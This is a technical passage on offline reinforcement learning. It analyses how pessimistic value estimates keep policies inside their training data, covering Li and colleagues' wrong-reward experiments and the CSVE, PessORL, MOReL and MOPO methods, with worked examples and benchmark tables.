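$$V_{\tilde r}^{\pi^\dagger}(d_0) - \Big(V_{\tilde r}^{\hat\pi}(d_0) - \lambda V_{c_\mu}^{\hat\pi}(d_0)\Big) \le \mathcal{E} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V_{c_\mu}^{\hat\pi}(d_0) \le \frac{\mathcal{E} + 2/(1-\gamma)}{\lambda}$$

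The second step uses the fact that two returns differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ when recorded rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\mathcal{E} = 1$ and $\lambda = 100$, the learned policy spends at most 0.21 discounted steps outside. Raising $\lambda$ to 1,000 lowers the limit to 0.021, but only if $\mathcal{E}$ stays at 1. In the bounds for several of the algorithms, $\mathcal{E}$ grows in proportion to the penalty and shrinks with more data, so at some point raising the penalty without adding data stops helping.

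### The bound on leaving

The main theorem limits both the chance of leaving and the loss in true return. With high probability,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr\big(\hat\pi \text{ has left the data by step } t\big) \le \iota, \qquad V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0) - V_r^{\hat\pi}(d_0) \le \epsilon + O(\iota)$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\iota$ goes to 0 as pessimism and the amount of data increase.

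The first bound weights early steps most heavily. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its left-hand side is only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, for a policy that stays inside for 500 steps and then always leaves. So $\iota$ can be small even if the policy is certain to leave late in a long run. The version for episodes of fixed length $H$ is easier to interpret because it bounds the probability of leaving at any point in the episode.

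The explicit penalty rate in the fixed-length version, $2H+1$, isn't always large enough. Li and colleagues derive it by assuming that any policy that can leave the data spends at least one step outside it on average, but an action with a 1% chance of leaving may add only 0.01 steps to that average. If there are finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty is still large enough, but it can be higher than $2H+1$.

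Their appendix proves admissibility for ATAC, PSPI, the penalized value iteration of Rashidinejad and colleagues, two methods that exclude rarely recorded actions (PPI and PQI), and four model-based methods (ARMOR, CPPO, MOReL and MOPO), though the argument for MOPO is only a sketch. The proofs are for tables of values, and some of them alter the algorithms, for example to allow negative values. The list is explicitly incomplete and omits BCQ, TD3+BC, CQL and IQL. These may still be admissible, but the theorem can't support a claim about them until someone proves that they are.

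### What the data must provide

The theorem applies only if some policy can stay inside the data forever from every starting state. This requires recordings at the starting states and no chance event on the policy's route that can lead outside the data. If every corridor has a wet patch that can turn a cart to an unrecorded angle, no such policy exists. A very low floor may still make the cart choose the driest route, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, or one where a person shoves the cart onto the ramp. Of the three ways an agent can reach an unseen state, the guarantee covers the agent's own choices, and chance events only when their results appear in the data.

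A second condition concerns return. Staying inside the data is useful only if the policies that stay are good ones. Li and colleagues call this positive data bias. A dataset is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if every policy that solves the constrained problem, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, loses at most $\epsilon$ of the true return (plus a term that shrinks with the violation). They give three cases in which this holds:

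- The wrong reward ranks the policies inside the data in the same order as the true reward.
- The data come from the best policy, so leaving its path means leaving the data.
- Longer recordings are better recordings, which they call length bias.

Length bias arises when somebody stops bad attempts early. For example, if a supervisor halts every cart that heads for the dock, the only long routes in the dataset will be good ones, even if the drivers are not good.

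Pessimism does harm when the data has the opposite bias. Suppose each recording stops when the cart delivers its load, and the log doesn't mark this as an ending. The delivery point then looks exactly like the dock. A low value floor there would spread backward to earlier states and steer the cart away from delivering its load. Li and colleagues warn that with a harmful bias, even the right reward would not lead to the right behavior.

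### The key and the lava

A small example shows the mechanism without neural networks. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid can move forward, turn left or turn right, and has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. The true reward is 1 for first reaching the key, $-1$ for lava and $-0.01$ for other moves. The dataset has 100 episodes that follow the same optimal route to the key and 400 that follow the same route into the lava. Recording stops at the lava, but the agent can stay at the key until the 20 steps run out.

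An imitator that takes the most common action follows the 400 and earns $-1.19$. Pessimistic value iteration trained on the true rewards earned 0.92, the best possible return. It earned the same return when Li and colleagues replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the original rewards.

The lava route ends in a state with no recorded actions, so it gets the floor value. The key route continues to the last step and never gets the floor value. The researchers had to change Jin and colleagues' algorithm by setting the floor low enough for each type of reward. The example is also as favorable as possible, since only one recorded route lasts all 20 steps.

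### Sixteen thousand agents with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 agents, including runs used to choose settings. They tested ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer (DT), which imitates recorded actions given a target return. They started with D4RL's simulated robot tasks, again with true, zero, random and negated rewards.

Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls. For the experiments with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the recorded steps in which the robot falls. Otherwise a fall would count as a permanent state inside the data, and an agent could satisfy the constraint by falling. Each pair in the table gives the normalized score with the true reward, then with zero rewards.

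| Dataset | Imitation | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53 | 85 / 94 | 95 / 88 | 57 / 53 | 85 / 55 | 62 / 64 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27 | 102 / 66 | 101 / 32 | 61 / 17 | 80 / 2 | 84 / 61 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68 | 87 / 77 | 88 / 71 | 78 / 63 | 81 / 2 | 77 / 76 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108 | 110 / 108 | 109 / 108 | 111 / 108 | 108 / 108 | 109 / 109 |
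| HalfCheetah, medium | 42 | 51 / 43 | 49 / 43 | 50 / 39 | 57 / 43 | 43 / 43 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 68 | 92 / 46 | 87 / 53 | 95 / 57 | 75 / 81 | 79 / 81 |

On the medium Hopper data, which come from a half-trained policy, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. ATAC scored higher on these data with no reward information than with the true reward. The medium-replay data come from many policies, so an agent can behave in many ways, good and bad, and still stay within the data. On those data, setting the rewards to zero lowered ATAC's score by about a third and PSPI's by about two thirds.

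The wrong-reward results did rely on the true reward in one place, the choice of settings. For each dataset and type of reward, the researchers tried up to four settings of ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL in the real environment and kept the one with the best true score, which nobody could do without the true reward. The choice was also noisy because it was based on two runs. With random rewards on Hopper's medium-expert data, PSPI averaged 101.1 in the runs used to choose settings but 58.8 in the ten final runs.

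IQL's results with zero rewards look like plain imitation because the correct values are then equal everywhere, so every advantage is zero and every recorded action gets the same weight. On the medium Hopper data, IQL scored 53.1 with zero rewards and imitation scored 53.3. IQL did worse than imitation on some other datasets, presumably because the learned values were not exactly equal. Its performance with zero rewards is therefore weak evidence for a survival effect. DT's scores hardly changed with the type of reward, but this is also weak evidence because DT has no pessimism.

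### Who stayed upright

Episode length measures avoidance more directly than the score does. The table gives the average number of steps before the robot fell, out of at most 1,000, for agents trained on negated rewards.

| Dataset | Recordings | Imitation | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 22 | 93 | 959 | 749 | 12 | 6 | 295 |
| Hopper, medium | 457 | 541 | 998 | 908 | 631 | 962 | 633 |
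| Walker2d, medium | 840 | 895 | 1,000 | 973 | 739 | 322 | 955 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 276 | 313 | 817 | 932 | 120 | 73 | 741 |

ATAC and PSPI, for which the theory applies at least in the tabular case, kept the robot up far longer than the policies that produced the data. The difference is most striking in the first row, where the data came from a random policy that falls after 22 steps on average. ATAC scored only 30.5 in that row, while experts that stay up for about as long score around 110. The agent avoided falling but moved forward much more slowly than an expert.

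Part of the improvement comes from removing the falls rather than from changing the reward. On the random Hopper data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and the falls left in, 18.8 with the true reward and the falls removed, and between 18.4 and 30.5 with wrong rewards. The wrong rewards should therefore be compared with 18.8, and their advantage over that score is smaller and less consistent than their advantage over 5.6.

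### Why CQL failed on Walker2d

With wrong rewards, CQL scored between $-0.2$ and 28 on Walker2d's medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data, compared with between 74 and 109 with the true reward. Li and colleagues write that it almost failed on all Walker2d datasets, but in their results it scored about 108 on the expert data with every type of reward.

The wrong rewards probably didn't cause most of the failure. With the true reward and only the falls removed, CQL's score on the medium data dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, almost the same as the 2.0 it got with zero rewards. IQL dropped from 78.4 to 39.3, while ATAC barely changed, from 86.8 to 86.4. The suggested explanation is that training becomes unstable without marked endings.

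The missing floor is a more specific possible explanation. Once the falls are removed, a recording ends in a state just before the fall, and the data contain no action taken from that state. ATAC's critic can lower the state's value. CQL and IQL back up whatever their networks output there, which the marked ending would have prevented before the removal. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by giving CQL an explicit floor at such states. If it is right, cut-off recordings are where pessimism about actions and pessimism about states differ in practice.

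### HalfCheetah, where every recording is equally long

Episodes with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, never end early. Every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so its length doesn't indicate its quality, and the agent has no early ending to avoid. An agent that stays within the data can repeat any recorded behavior. When trained with wrong rewards, most agents did at best about as well as imitation learning.

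The reward can still influence which recorded behavior a constrained agent picks. The medium-expert data mix recordings from a half-trained policy with recordings from an expert. With negated rewards, ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2, IQL 37.9 and CQL 42.4, while the half-trained policy's recordings average 40.7. So the agents seem to have picked the worse of the two recorded behaviors, which is the correct solution to the constrained problem when the reward is negated. On the expert data, which contain only one kind of behavior, ATAC scored between 92 and 94 with every type of reward.

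Li and colleagues conclude that varied data raise the best return an agent can reach with the right reward but make its performance depend more on that reward. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) offers some indirect evidence from job scheduling. An offline learner did well on data from random schedules because they include more of the choices that would otherwise be untried and that a pessimistic learner would therefore undervalue. The advantage shrank or reversed when the recordings were incomplete or the reward did not match the objective.

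### Reaching a goal, and the role of the discount

Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, reverses the relation between length and quality, because a good attempt stops at the goal while a failed one continues for 500 steps. Li and colleagues ended each episode at the goal and marked that as a real ending, so success counted as staying inside the data forever. They add that without the mark, all recordings would have the same length and there would generally be no positive bias.

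The training data for each task consisted of 110 recordings, ten from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with added noise. The trained agents were tested on 50 new goals. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards matched or beat imitation on most of the 15 tasks. On the peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time. Negating the true reward raised ATAC's success rate from 82% to 92% but lowered IQL's from 60% to 11%, and CQL never exceeded 8%. On the bin-picking task, ATAC did worse than imitation with every reward.

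Negated rewards are a hard test because the agent now earns reward for every step it spends failing. An agent that wanders for 500 steps could collect up to 1 per step, whereas one that reaches the goal gets 0 from then on. The floor at the time limit has to outweigh the wandering agent's total reward, even from 500 steps away.

The settings suggest that pessimism can only just keep the agent inside the data. With $\gamma = 0.998$ and values allowed to fall to $-1{,}000$, wandering is worth at most $316 - 367 = -51$ from the start, which is below 0. With the settings used for the D4RL robots, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of $-200$, wandering would be worth up to $99 - 1 = 98$, and an agent that maximized these values would wander. Whether the same pessimism keeps an agent inside the data therefore depends on how far away the edge is.

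### Filtering out unsafe recordings

If low values keep an agent inside the data, deleting every unsafe transition from the data might make the agent safe. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots incur a cost for unsafe events. They removed every transition with a cost and ran ATAC and PSPI unchanged. ATAC stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialized method for each task, which trained on all the data and was given the limit, stayed within it on seven.

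This is a good result for such a crude filter, but it falls well short of the claim that a pessimistic agent visits only safe states with high probability. After filtering, the data contained no transitions with a cost, so the agent had left the data whenever it incurred one. Even on its best task, ATAC incurred a total cost of about 17. The researchers call the results preliminary, and they rest on three runs per task.

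### How later work uses the wrong-reward test

Li and colleagues propose estimating the positive bias of every benchmark dataset by training on it with wrong rewards. The estimate is $\hat J^*/(\hat J^* - J_{\min})$, where $\hat J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\min}$ is the lowest return an algorithm gets from the three wrong rewards. It depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. If we use a score of 100 for the best return, the bias of Hopper's medium data is $100/(100 - 91.5) = 11.8$ with ATAC and $100/(100 - 36.9) = 1.6$ with CQL.

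Researchers who learn rewards from human preferences have adopted the test because they need datasets on which a better reward leads to a better policy. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests each dataset with the same three wrong rewards and treats a high score as a sign that the dataset is unsuitable. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports, for every task, a reference score from IQL trained with zero rewards. It notes that on purely expert data, offline algorithms largely ignore the reward and behave like imitation learning.

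Both confirm that benchmarks have this problem, but neither tests the explanation. IQL with zero rewards is close to imitation, so a more pessimistic algorithm might still do well without rewards on data where the reference score is low. On Hopper's medium data with zero rewards, IQL scored 53.1 and ATAC scored 94.0.

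## Methods that also lower the value of unseen states

BCQ, TD3+BC, CQL and IQL leave the value of the loading dock, where every recording stops, to whatever their networks output. Four other methods also train the values of unseen states. Because the dataset doesn't contain these states, each method has to generate them, and how it does so largely determines which states' values it lowers. Conservative state value estimation (CSVE) and PessORL add a penalty to the value function. MOReL and MOPO learn a simulator from the data and penalize the policy for entering parts of it that the data covers poorly.

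### CSVE: a penalty on the state value

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, move CQL's penalty from actions to states. CSVE lowers $V$ at states from a chosen distribution $d$ and raises it at states from the dataset, whose distribution is $d_u$:

$$\min_V\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_u}\big[(y(s)-V(s))^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[V(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_u}[V(s)]\Big)$$

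In a table of values, the solution at a recorded state is $V(s) = y(s) - \alpha\,(d(s)/d_u(s) - 1)$, where $y(s)$ is the Bellman target. With $\alpha = 1$, the value of a state that makes up 1% of the data and 3% of $d$ is 2 below its target, while the value of a state that makes up 2% of the data and 1% of $d$ is 0.5 above it. At a state with no data, the value keeps falling, as it does for unrecorded actions in CQL.

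CSVE gets the states for $d$ from a learned model, an ensemble of five networks that predict the next state. It takes a recorded state, draws an action from the current policy and penalizes the next state that the model predicts. If the policy takes the ramp at the junction, CSVE lowers the value of the state that the model predicts will follow. The model predicts only one step ahead, so its errors can't build up over a long simulated run.

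Chen and colleagues describe the result as a soft "river" of low values around the dataset, but their settings don't guarantee one. The weight $\alpha$ adjusts automatically during training and shrinks whenever the average value of the predicted states exceeds that of the recorded states by less than 10. Unseen states can therefore keep a somewhat higher average value than recorded ones without triggering the penalty.

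### What CSVE's lower bound covers

By the main theorem, for a large enough $\alpha$, the average estimated value under $d$ is at most the true average, provided every state in $d$ also occurs in the dataset. The theorem therefore covers rare states, such as a seldom-used corridor, but not unseen ones, such as the ramp.

The proof also has a gap at recorded states. It assumes that the penalties, added up over the future, are positive on average under $d$, which isn't true for every $d$. One counterexample is a world with exact data and two states, a junction and a corridor. The drivers spent half their time in each, while $d$ puts 60% on the junction and 40% on the corridor. The policy drives from the junction into the corridor and stays there.

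With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss raises the corridor's value by 0.2 at every step, which adds up to $0.2/(1 - 0.9) = 2$ after discounting. The loss lowers the junction's value by 0.2, but the backup from the corridor adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so the junction's estimate is 1.6 too high. The average under $d$ is $0.6 \times 1.6 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.76$ too high, and a larger $\alpha$ increases the error.

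A second theorem, which limits overestimation on the data's own states to the sampling error, fails in the same example. The average value over those states is 1.8 too high, even though the data are exact and there is no sampling error. A bound does hold for the average value at the starting states if $d$ matches the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state.

### From state values to actions

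A state value alone doesn't tell an agent what to do. CSVE also trains a Q-network, with the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ at recorded next states, and extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression, as IQL does. It then adds a bonus for actions whose predicted results look good:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(\hat s')\big]$$

Here $\hat s'$ is the next state the model predicts. The bonus is the most direct way for a low value on the ramp to influence the policy. If CSVE values the predicted ramp state at $-20$ and the next corridor state at 10, and each step earns 1, then turning right at the junction scores $1 + 0.9(-20) = -17$ and going straight scores $1 + 0.9(10) = 10$. Because the bonus applies only at recorded states, it teaches the cart to avoid the ramp but doesn't train it on how to act there.

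On 15 D4RL datasets for simulated running robots, CSVE averaged 74.8, IQL 69.7, TD3+BC 67.5 and CQL 67.4. PBRL, which uses a large ensemble and needs more computation, averaged 76.7. Hopper medium alone accounts for 40% of CSVE's lead over CQL. On 12 robot-hand datasets, CSVE averaged 53.8 and IQL 47.6, but the whole lead comes from the pen-turning task.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The closest test is against AWAC, an older algorithm that Chen and colleagues describe as CSVE without the penalty and the bonus. AWAC averaged 65.8 on the running robots, but more than half of the gap between it and CSVE comes from HalfCheetah's expert data. AWAC scored higher on eight of the 15 datasets, although Chen and colleagues write in the text that CSVE won nine. So the benefit of penalizing states is uncertain even for ordinary test episodes, and none of these tests starts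 the agent in an unseen state.

Chen and colleagues also tried generating unseen states without a model, by adding random noise to recorded ones. On Hopper's medium data, CSVE scored 99.4 with the model and 36.9, 46.1 and 18.4 with three levels of noise. On Walker2d's medium data, the scores were closer, at 82.5 with the model and between 75.5 and 81.5 with noise. No single noise level worked across tasks. This may be partly because noise changes each measurement separately, which can produce postures that no robot could reach.

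### PessORL: a penalty weighted by disagreement

PessORL, the algorithm in *Dealing with the Unknown*, keeps CQL's loss and adds a term for states:

$$\varepsilon\Big(\log\sum_s \zeta(s)\,e^{V(s)} - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}[V(s)]\Big)$$

$V(s)$ is the average Q-value of the policy's actions. The sum covers random states, which for the simulated robots lie within ten standard deviations of the average recorded state. The weight $\zeta(s)$ is proportional to the disagreement between five learned models' predictions of what happens next. The penalty therefore falls mostly on high-value states where these predictions disagree. A state's term in the sum grows exponentially with its value but only proportionally with the disagreement, so a value that is 3 higher offsets a disagreement 20 times smaller.

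The weighting seems to matter. Returns on two datasets fell below CQL's when the researchers weighted all sampled states equally, and also when they subtracted the disagreement directly from the Q-values.

The first theorem gives a lower bound on the true value at every state, including unseen ones, but it assumes that the learner knows the exact rewards and transitions, which an offline learner doesn't know for the ramp. Once the analysis allows for sampling error, the bound covers only recorded states and actions. The theorem also limits the ratio $\varepsilon/\alpha$, and the limit is zero if the policy copies the drivers exactly at any state where the penalized and recorded distributions differ. A second theorem shows that a large enough $\varepsilon$ makes the average value of the penalized states lower than that of the recorded ones.

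### Starting from unseen places

PessORL's maze test is the most relevant experiment on these four methods because it puts the agent in states outside the data. The training data consists of about 1,000 expert recordings, all from the same start to the same goal, but in testing the agent has to reach that goal from a random point. Averaged over three runs, PessORL earned higher returns in both mazes than CQL, plain imitation and the other baselines.

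Avoidance alone can't explain this result, since the agent doesn't choose its starting point. The proposed explanation is that the agent moves back toward the data because values are higher there. But the loss doesn't teach it which actions lead back. Bellman backups run only at recorded states, and at a sampled unseen state the penalty lowers the value of whichever action the policy currently favors, even if that action leads back to the data. Any preference for the right direction has to come from how the network generalizes between neighboring points, which is easier for positions in a small maze than for a robot's postures. The result shows that training on unseen states can improve behavior there, but not that the penalty reliably selects good actions. Returning to the data also isn't always cautious, since the cart may have to go down the ramp to get there.

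PessORL scored higher than CQL on 22 of 24 D4RL datasets. It averaged 61.6 on the 16 running-robot datasets, compared with 55.1 for CQL, but a third of that gap comes from one dataset for a four-legged robot. On HalfCheetah's expert data, PessORL scored 71.3, CQL 80.2 and plain imitation 94.2. *Dealing with the Unknown* attributes such results to value estimates that are too low.

PessORL turns off its state penalty when the gap between the weighted maximum value and the average value of recorded states is below a budget, set to 0 for Hopper, 10 for the other running robots and 20 for the robot hand. As a check, the researchers report that the highest value at any state minus the average value of recorded states stayed at or below zero on a Hopper dataset. A maximum over all states can't be lower than an average over some of them, so they presumably took the maximum over sampled states.

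### MOReL: unknown actions lead to a halt

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) learns a simulator and trains the policy inside it. A detector divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In the theory, a pair is known if the simulator's error there is provably at most $\alpha$. In practice, four networks predict the next state, and a pair counts as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold. An unknown pair sends the simulated agent to HALT, an extra state it can't leave, where every step earns $-\kappa$.

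With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, HALT is worth $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$. Suppose the detector marks every action on the ramp as unknown. In the description of MOReL, each unknown pair has a reward of $-\kappa$, so every action on the ramp is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -10$. In the formal definition, however, the reward is $-\kappa$ only in HALT itself, and the step that leads there keeps its ordinary reward.

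*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its method amounts to planning in a simulator like MOReL's, except that unknown state-action pairs end the episode with no further reward or penalty. The table gives the value of each action on the ramp under the three rules.

| Action on the ramp | Ordinary reward | $-\kappa$, then HALT | Ordinary reward, then HALT | Ordinary reward, then the episode ends |
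|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | −10 | −9 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | −10 | −8.5 | 0.5 |
| Call staff | −0.1 | −10 | −9.1 | −0.1 |

Under the first rule, all three actions tie. Shifting probability from accelerating to braking doesn't change the objective, so training doesn't favor either, and the policy's output on the ramp depends on what it learned elsewhere. Under the other two rules, the immediate reward breaks the tie in favor of accelerating, which earns something before the simulation stops. None of the rules accounts for the action's real consequences.

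The tie depends on the detector marking every action as unknown. If the four networks agree that a braking cart stays where it is, braking is a known action with a value of 0, which is higher than the $-10$ for an unknown action. MOReL can then learn to brake at a state that isn't in the data. But networks trained only on flat floors might also wrongly agree that an accelerating cart on the ramp will behave as it does in a corridor.

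### What MOReL guarantees

For any policy, the average return in the simulator is at most the true average return, plus terms for errors in the model and in the starting distribution. With enough data and perfect planning, the return that the learned policy loses compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $T$ is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 14.6 if this happens after 3 steps and 2.4 if it happens after 20. The largest possible loss is 20. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can avoid a loss of this order, up to a logarithmic factor.

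The guarantee requires a detector that certifies the model's accuracy, which agreement between four networks does not do. Li and colleagues analyze MOReL as a pessimistic algorithm that keeps its policy inside the data, but they prove their result for a variant that learns the rewards and uses a definition of known pairs that is easier to compute. Both guarantees are averages over starting states, so neither gives any assurance for a cart that somebody pushes onto the ramp.

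On 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and CQL 54.9. MOReL's two largest advantages over CQL were on Hopper, where it scored 93.6 against 48.6 on the medium-replay data and 53.6 against 10.8 on the random data. The baseline scores come from other publications, and MOReL's are averages over three runs.

Without the HALT state, the same kind of training in a learned simulator matched algorithms such as BCQ at first, but the policy's real return often fell sharply after a few hundred training rounds. With the HALT state, the real return rose steadily, and the simulated return never substantially exceeded it. This is good evidence that the HALT state stops a policy from exploiting the simulator's errors.

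### MOPO: paying for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a gradual penalty instead of a halt. The policy trains in a learned simulator with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the simulator's error for that state and action. The derivation starts from the fact that the simulated and the true return differ only because the simulator predicts wrong next states. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, no state's value is larger in size than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which limits how much a wrong prediction can matter. Subtracting $\lambda u$ with $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ at every step therefore makes the simulated return a lower bound on the true one.

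With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda$ is 9. On the ramp, suppose braking earns 0 with an error limit of 0.05, so its penalized reward is $-0.45$. Accelerating earns 0.5. If its error limit is 0.1, its penalized reward is $-0.4$, and it ranks above braking for that step. If the limit is 0.2, its penalized reward is $-1.3$, and braking ranks higher. MOPO's penalty can therefore favor a cautious action in an unseen state, but only if the alternatives have sufficiently higher error limits.

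MOPO also allows a policy to pass through uncertain states and then return to known ones. Suppose a shortcut requires one step with a reward of 1 and an error limit of 0.2, after which the cart is on a known route worth 10. Under MOPO the shortcut is worth $1 - 1.8 + 9 = 8.2$, so the policy would choose it over a known route worth 8. If MOReL's detector marks that step as unknown, the shortcut is worth $-10$.

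The guarantee is that the learned policy's true return is at least that of any other policy, minus $2\lambda$ times the total of the error limit $u$ along the other policy's simulated path. If $\lambda = 9$ and the best policy's total is 0.1, the learned policy's return is at most 1.8 below the best policy's. The guarantee requires $u$ to be a true upper limit on the error. Yu and colleagues instead ran the method with $u$ set to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee, and they chose $\lambda$ by hand.

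A predicted standard deviation mainly measures randomness in the environment, not model uncertainty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that later researchers instead tried measures based on the whole ensemble in MOPO. On the ramp, the standard deviation is itself extrapolated. Kang and colleagues found larger predicted variances on unfamiliar inputs, which is some support for using the standard deviation, but they did not test simulators of this kind.

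Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO on two tasks that require going beyond the recorded data. For the first, they took recordings of a HalfCheetah robot learning to run and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping while running. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recording and 1,070 for the best of the model-free offline methods. The same simulator-based training without the penalty scored 2,971. In the second task, a four-legged robot had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. MOPO scored 2,531, only 9% more than the best recording, but the version without the penalty scored 14.

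These results are evidence that a policy can act well at states outside its data, at least when a learned simulator extends to them. They don't test caution, because the new rewards encouraged the robot to go to those states.

### Which unseen states the training reaches

The table compares the source of the unseen states and whether the policy trains at them.

| Method | Where the unseen states come from | What it lowers | Policy training at those states |
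|---|---|---|---|
| CSVE | One model step from a recorded state, using the policy's action | $V$ at the predicted state | None |
| PessORL | Random states around the data, weighted by model disagreement | $V$, through the Q-values of the policy's actions | None |
| MOReL | Simulated episodes from the dataset's starting states | The value of unknown pairs, through HALT | Yes, until an unknown action ends the episode |
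| MOPO | Short simulated runs from recorded states | The reward, by the estimated uncertainty | Yes, with a penalized reward for every action |

If a porter pushes the cart onto the ramp, the cart's state may differ from every state PessORL samples. If the recorded tilt has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the samples reach only about 1 degree, but the ramp is tilted 8 degrees. The samples also rarely lie close to the data when a robot has many measurements. With Hopper's 11 measurements, only about two in a million samples drawn uniformly within ten standard deviations of the mean would lie within three standard deviations on every measurement.

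CSVE, MOReL and MOPO have the opposite limitation. They generate states that the model predicts the policy would reach by its own actions. Once the policy learns to stay off the ramp, few simulated runs go there, so the cart gets less training there. The simulator also doesn't include shoves unless someone adds them.

MOPO can also leave values untrained at the last states of its short runs, a problem Sims and colleagues found in methods of this kind. A more accurate simulator doesn't help, because MOPO's ideal penalty shrinks to zero as the simulator's error does.

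None of the four methods applies its penalty after deployment, so the policy extrapolates at states that training didn't reach, as it does with CQL or TD3+BC.

### Comparisons with newer methods

The scores for these methods date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't show how the methods would rank against baselines from 2025 and 2026. They are also hard to compare with each other. CQL's score on Hopper's medium data is 86.6 in the comparison by Kidambi and colleagues, 63.0 in *Dealing with the Unknown* and 53.0 in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, who used a newer version of the datasets. This spread is larger than most of the reported advantages of these methods over CQL.

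The ideas behind MOReL and MOPO are still in use. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method for penalizing a learned model outside its data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots and penalizes uncertainty caused by a lack of data. This penalty is closer to what MOPO's theory requires than the standard deviation MOPO originally used.

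## Why a low value estimate does not produce a cautious action

CSVE, PessORL, MOReL and MOPO can give the ramp a very low value, which keeps the cart from turning onto it. A cart already on the ramp picks an action by comparing the actions' values. If all the values fall by the same amount, the same action still has the highest value.

### Subtracting the same amount from every action

Call the unseen state $u$, and suppose a method lowers every Q-value there by the same amount $c$. The action with the highest value stays the same:

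$$\operatorname*{argmax}_a\big[Q(u,a) - c\big] = \operatorname*{argmax}_a Q(u,a)$$

Other ways of turning values into actions give the same result. A policy that picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$ multiplies every term by $e^{-c}$, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Advantage-weighted regression uses $Q - V$, and the subtraction lowers both by $c$. An actor that climbs the Q-function follows its slope with respect to the action, and a constant has no slope. (TD3+BC is a partial exception, because it divides by the average size of the Q-values. If that average falls from 100 to 80 in the corridor example, the actor steers 0.31 instead of 0.25, slightly further from the recorded action.)

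CSVE penalizes $V$, a single number for the whole state, so its penalty can't favor one action over another at that state. PessORL's penalty treats actions differently, mostly lowering the value of whichever action the policy currently prefers. In a table of values, that action's value falls until it matches another's, and from then on they fall together. The result is close to a tie. MOReL produces a tie directly when every action at a state counts as unknown.

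### An agent at state u

Suppose that stopping at $u$ is truly worth 2, because staff will collect the cart, and that going on is worth $-10$, because the cart crashes. The network was trained without data from $u$ and predicts 1 for stopping and 6 for going on. One step earlier, at the junction, the cart can enter $u$, earning no immediate reward, or take a known route worth 3. The discount factor is 0.9.

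| Values at $u$ | Stop | Go on | Choice at $u$ | Value of entering $u$ | Choice at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | −10 | Stop | 1.8 | Known route |
| Predicted | 1 | 6 | Go on | 5.4 | Enter $u$ |
| Predicted, minus 20 for both actions | −19 | −14 | Go on | −12.6 | Known route |
| Predicted, minus 16 for going on only | 1 | −10 | Stop | 0.9 | Known route |

Subtracting 20 makes both estimates valid lower bounds, since $-19$ is below 2 and $-14$ is below $-10$. It also helps the cart at the junction, which now takes a route worth 3 instead of one that would have earned $-9$. But if somebody pushes the cart into $u$, it still goes on and crashes, losing 12 compared with stopping, just as it would without pessimism.

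Subtracting 3 from both estimates would change the choice at the junction, because entering $u$ would then be worth only $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. Subtracting 16 is enough to make both estimates valid. But subtracting the same amount from both, however large, never makes the cart stop. It stops only if the estimate for going on is reduced by over 5 more than the estimate for stopping, as in the last row, and nothing in the data indicates which estimate should be reduced more.

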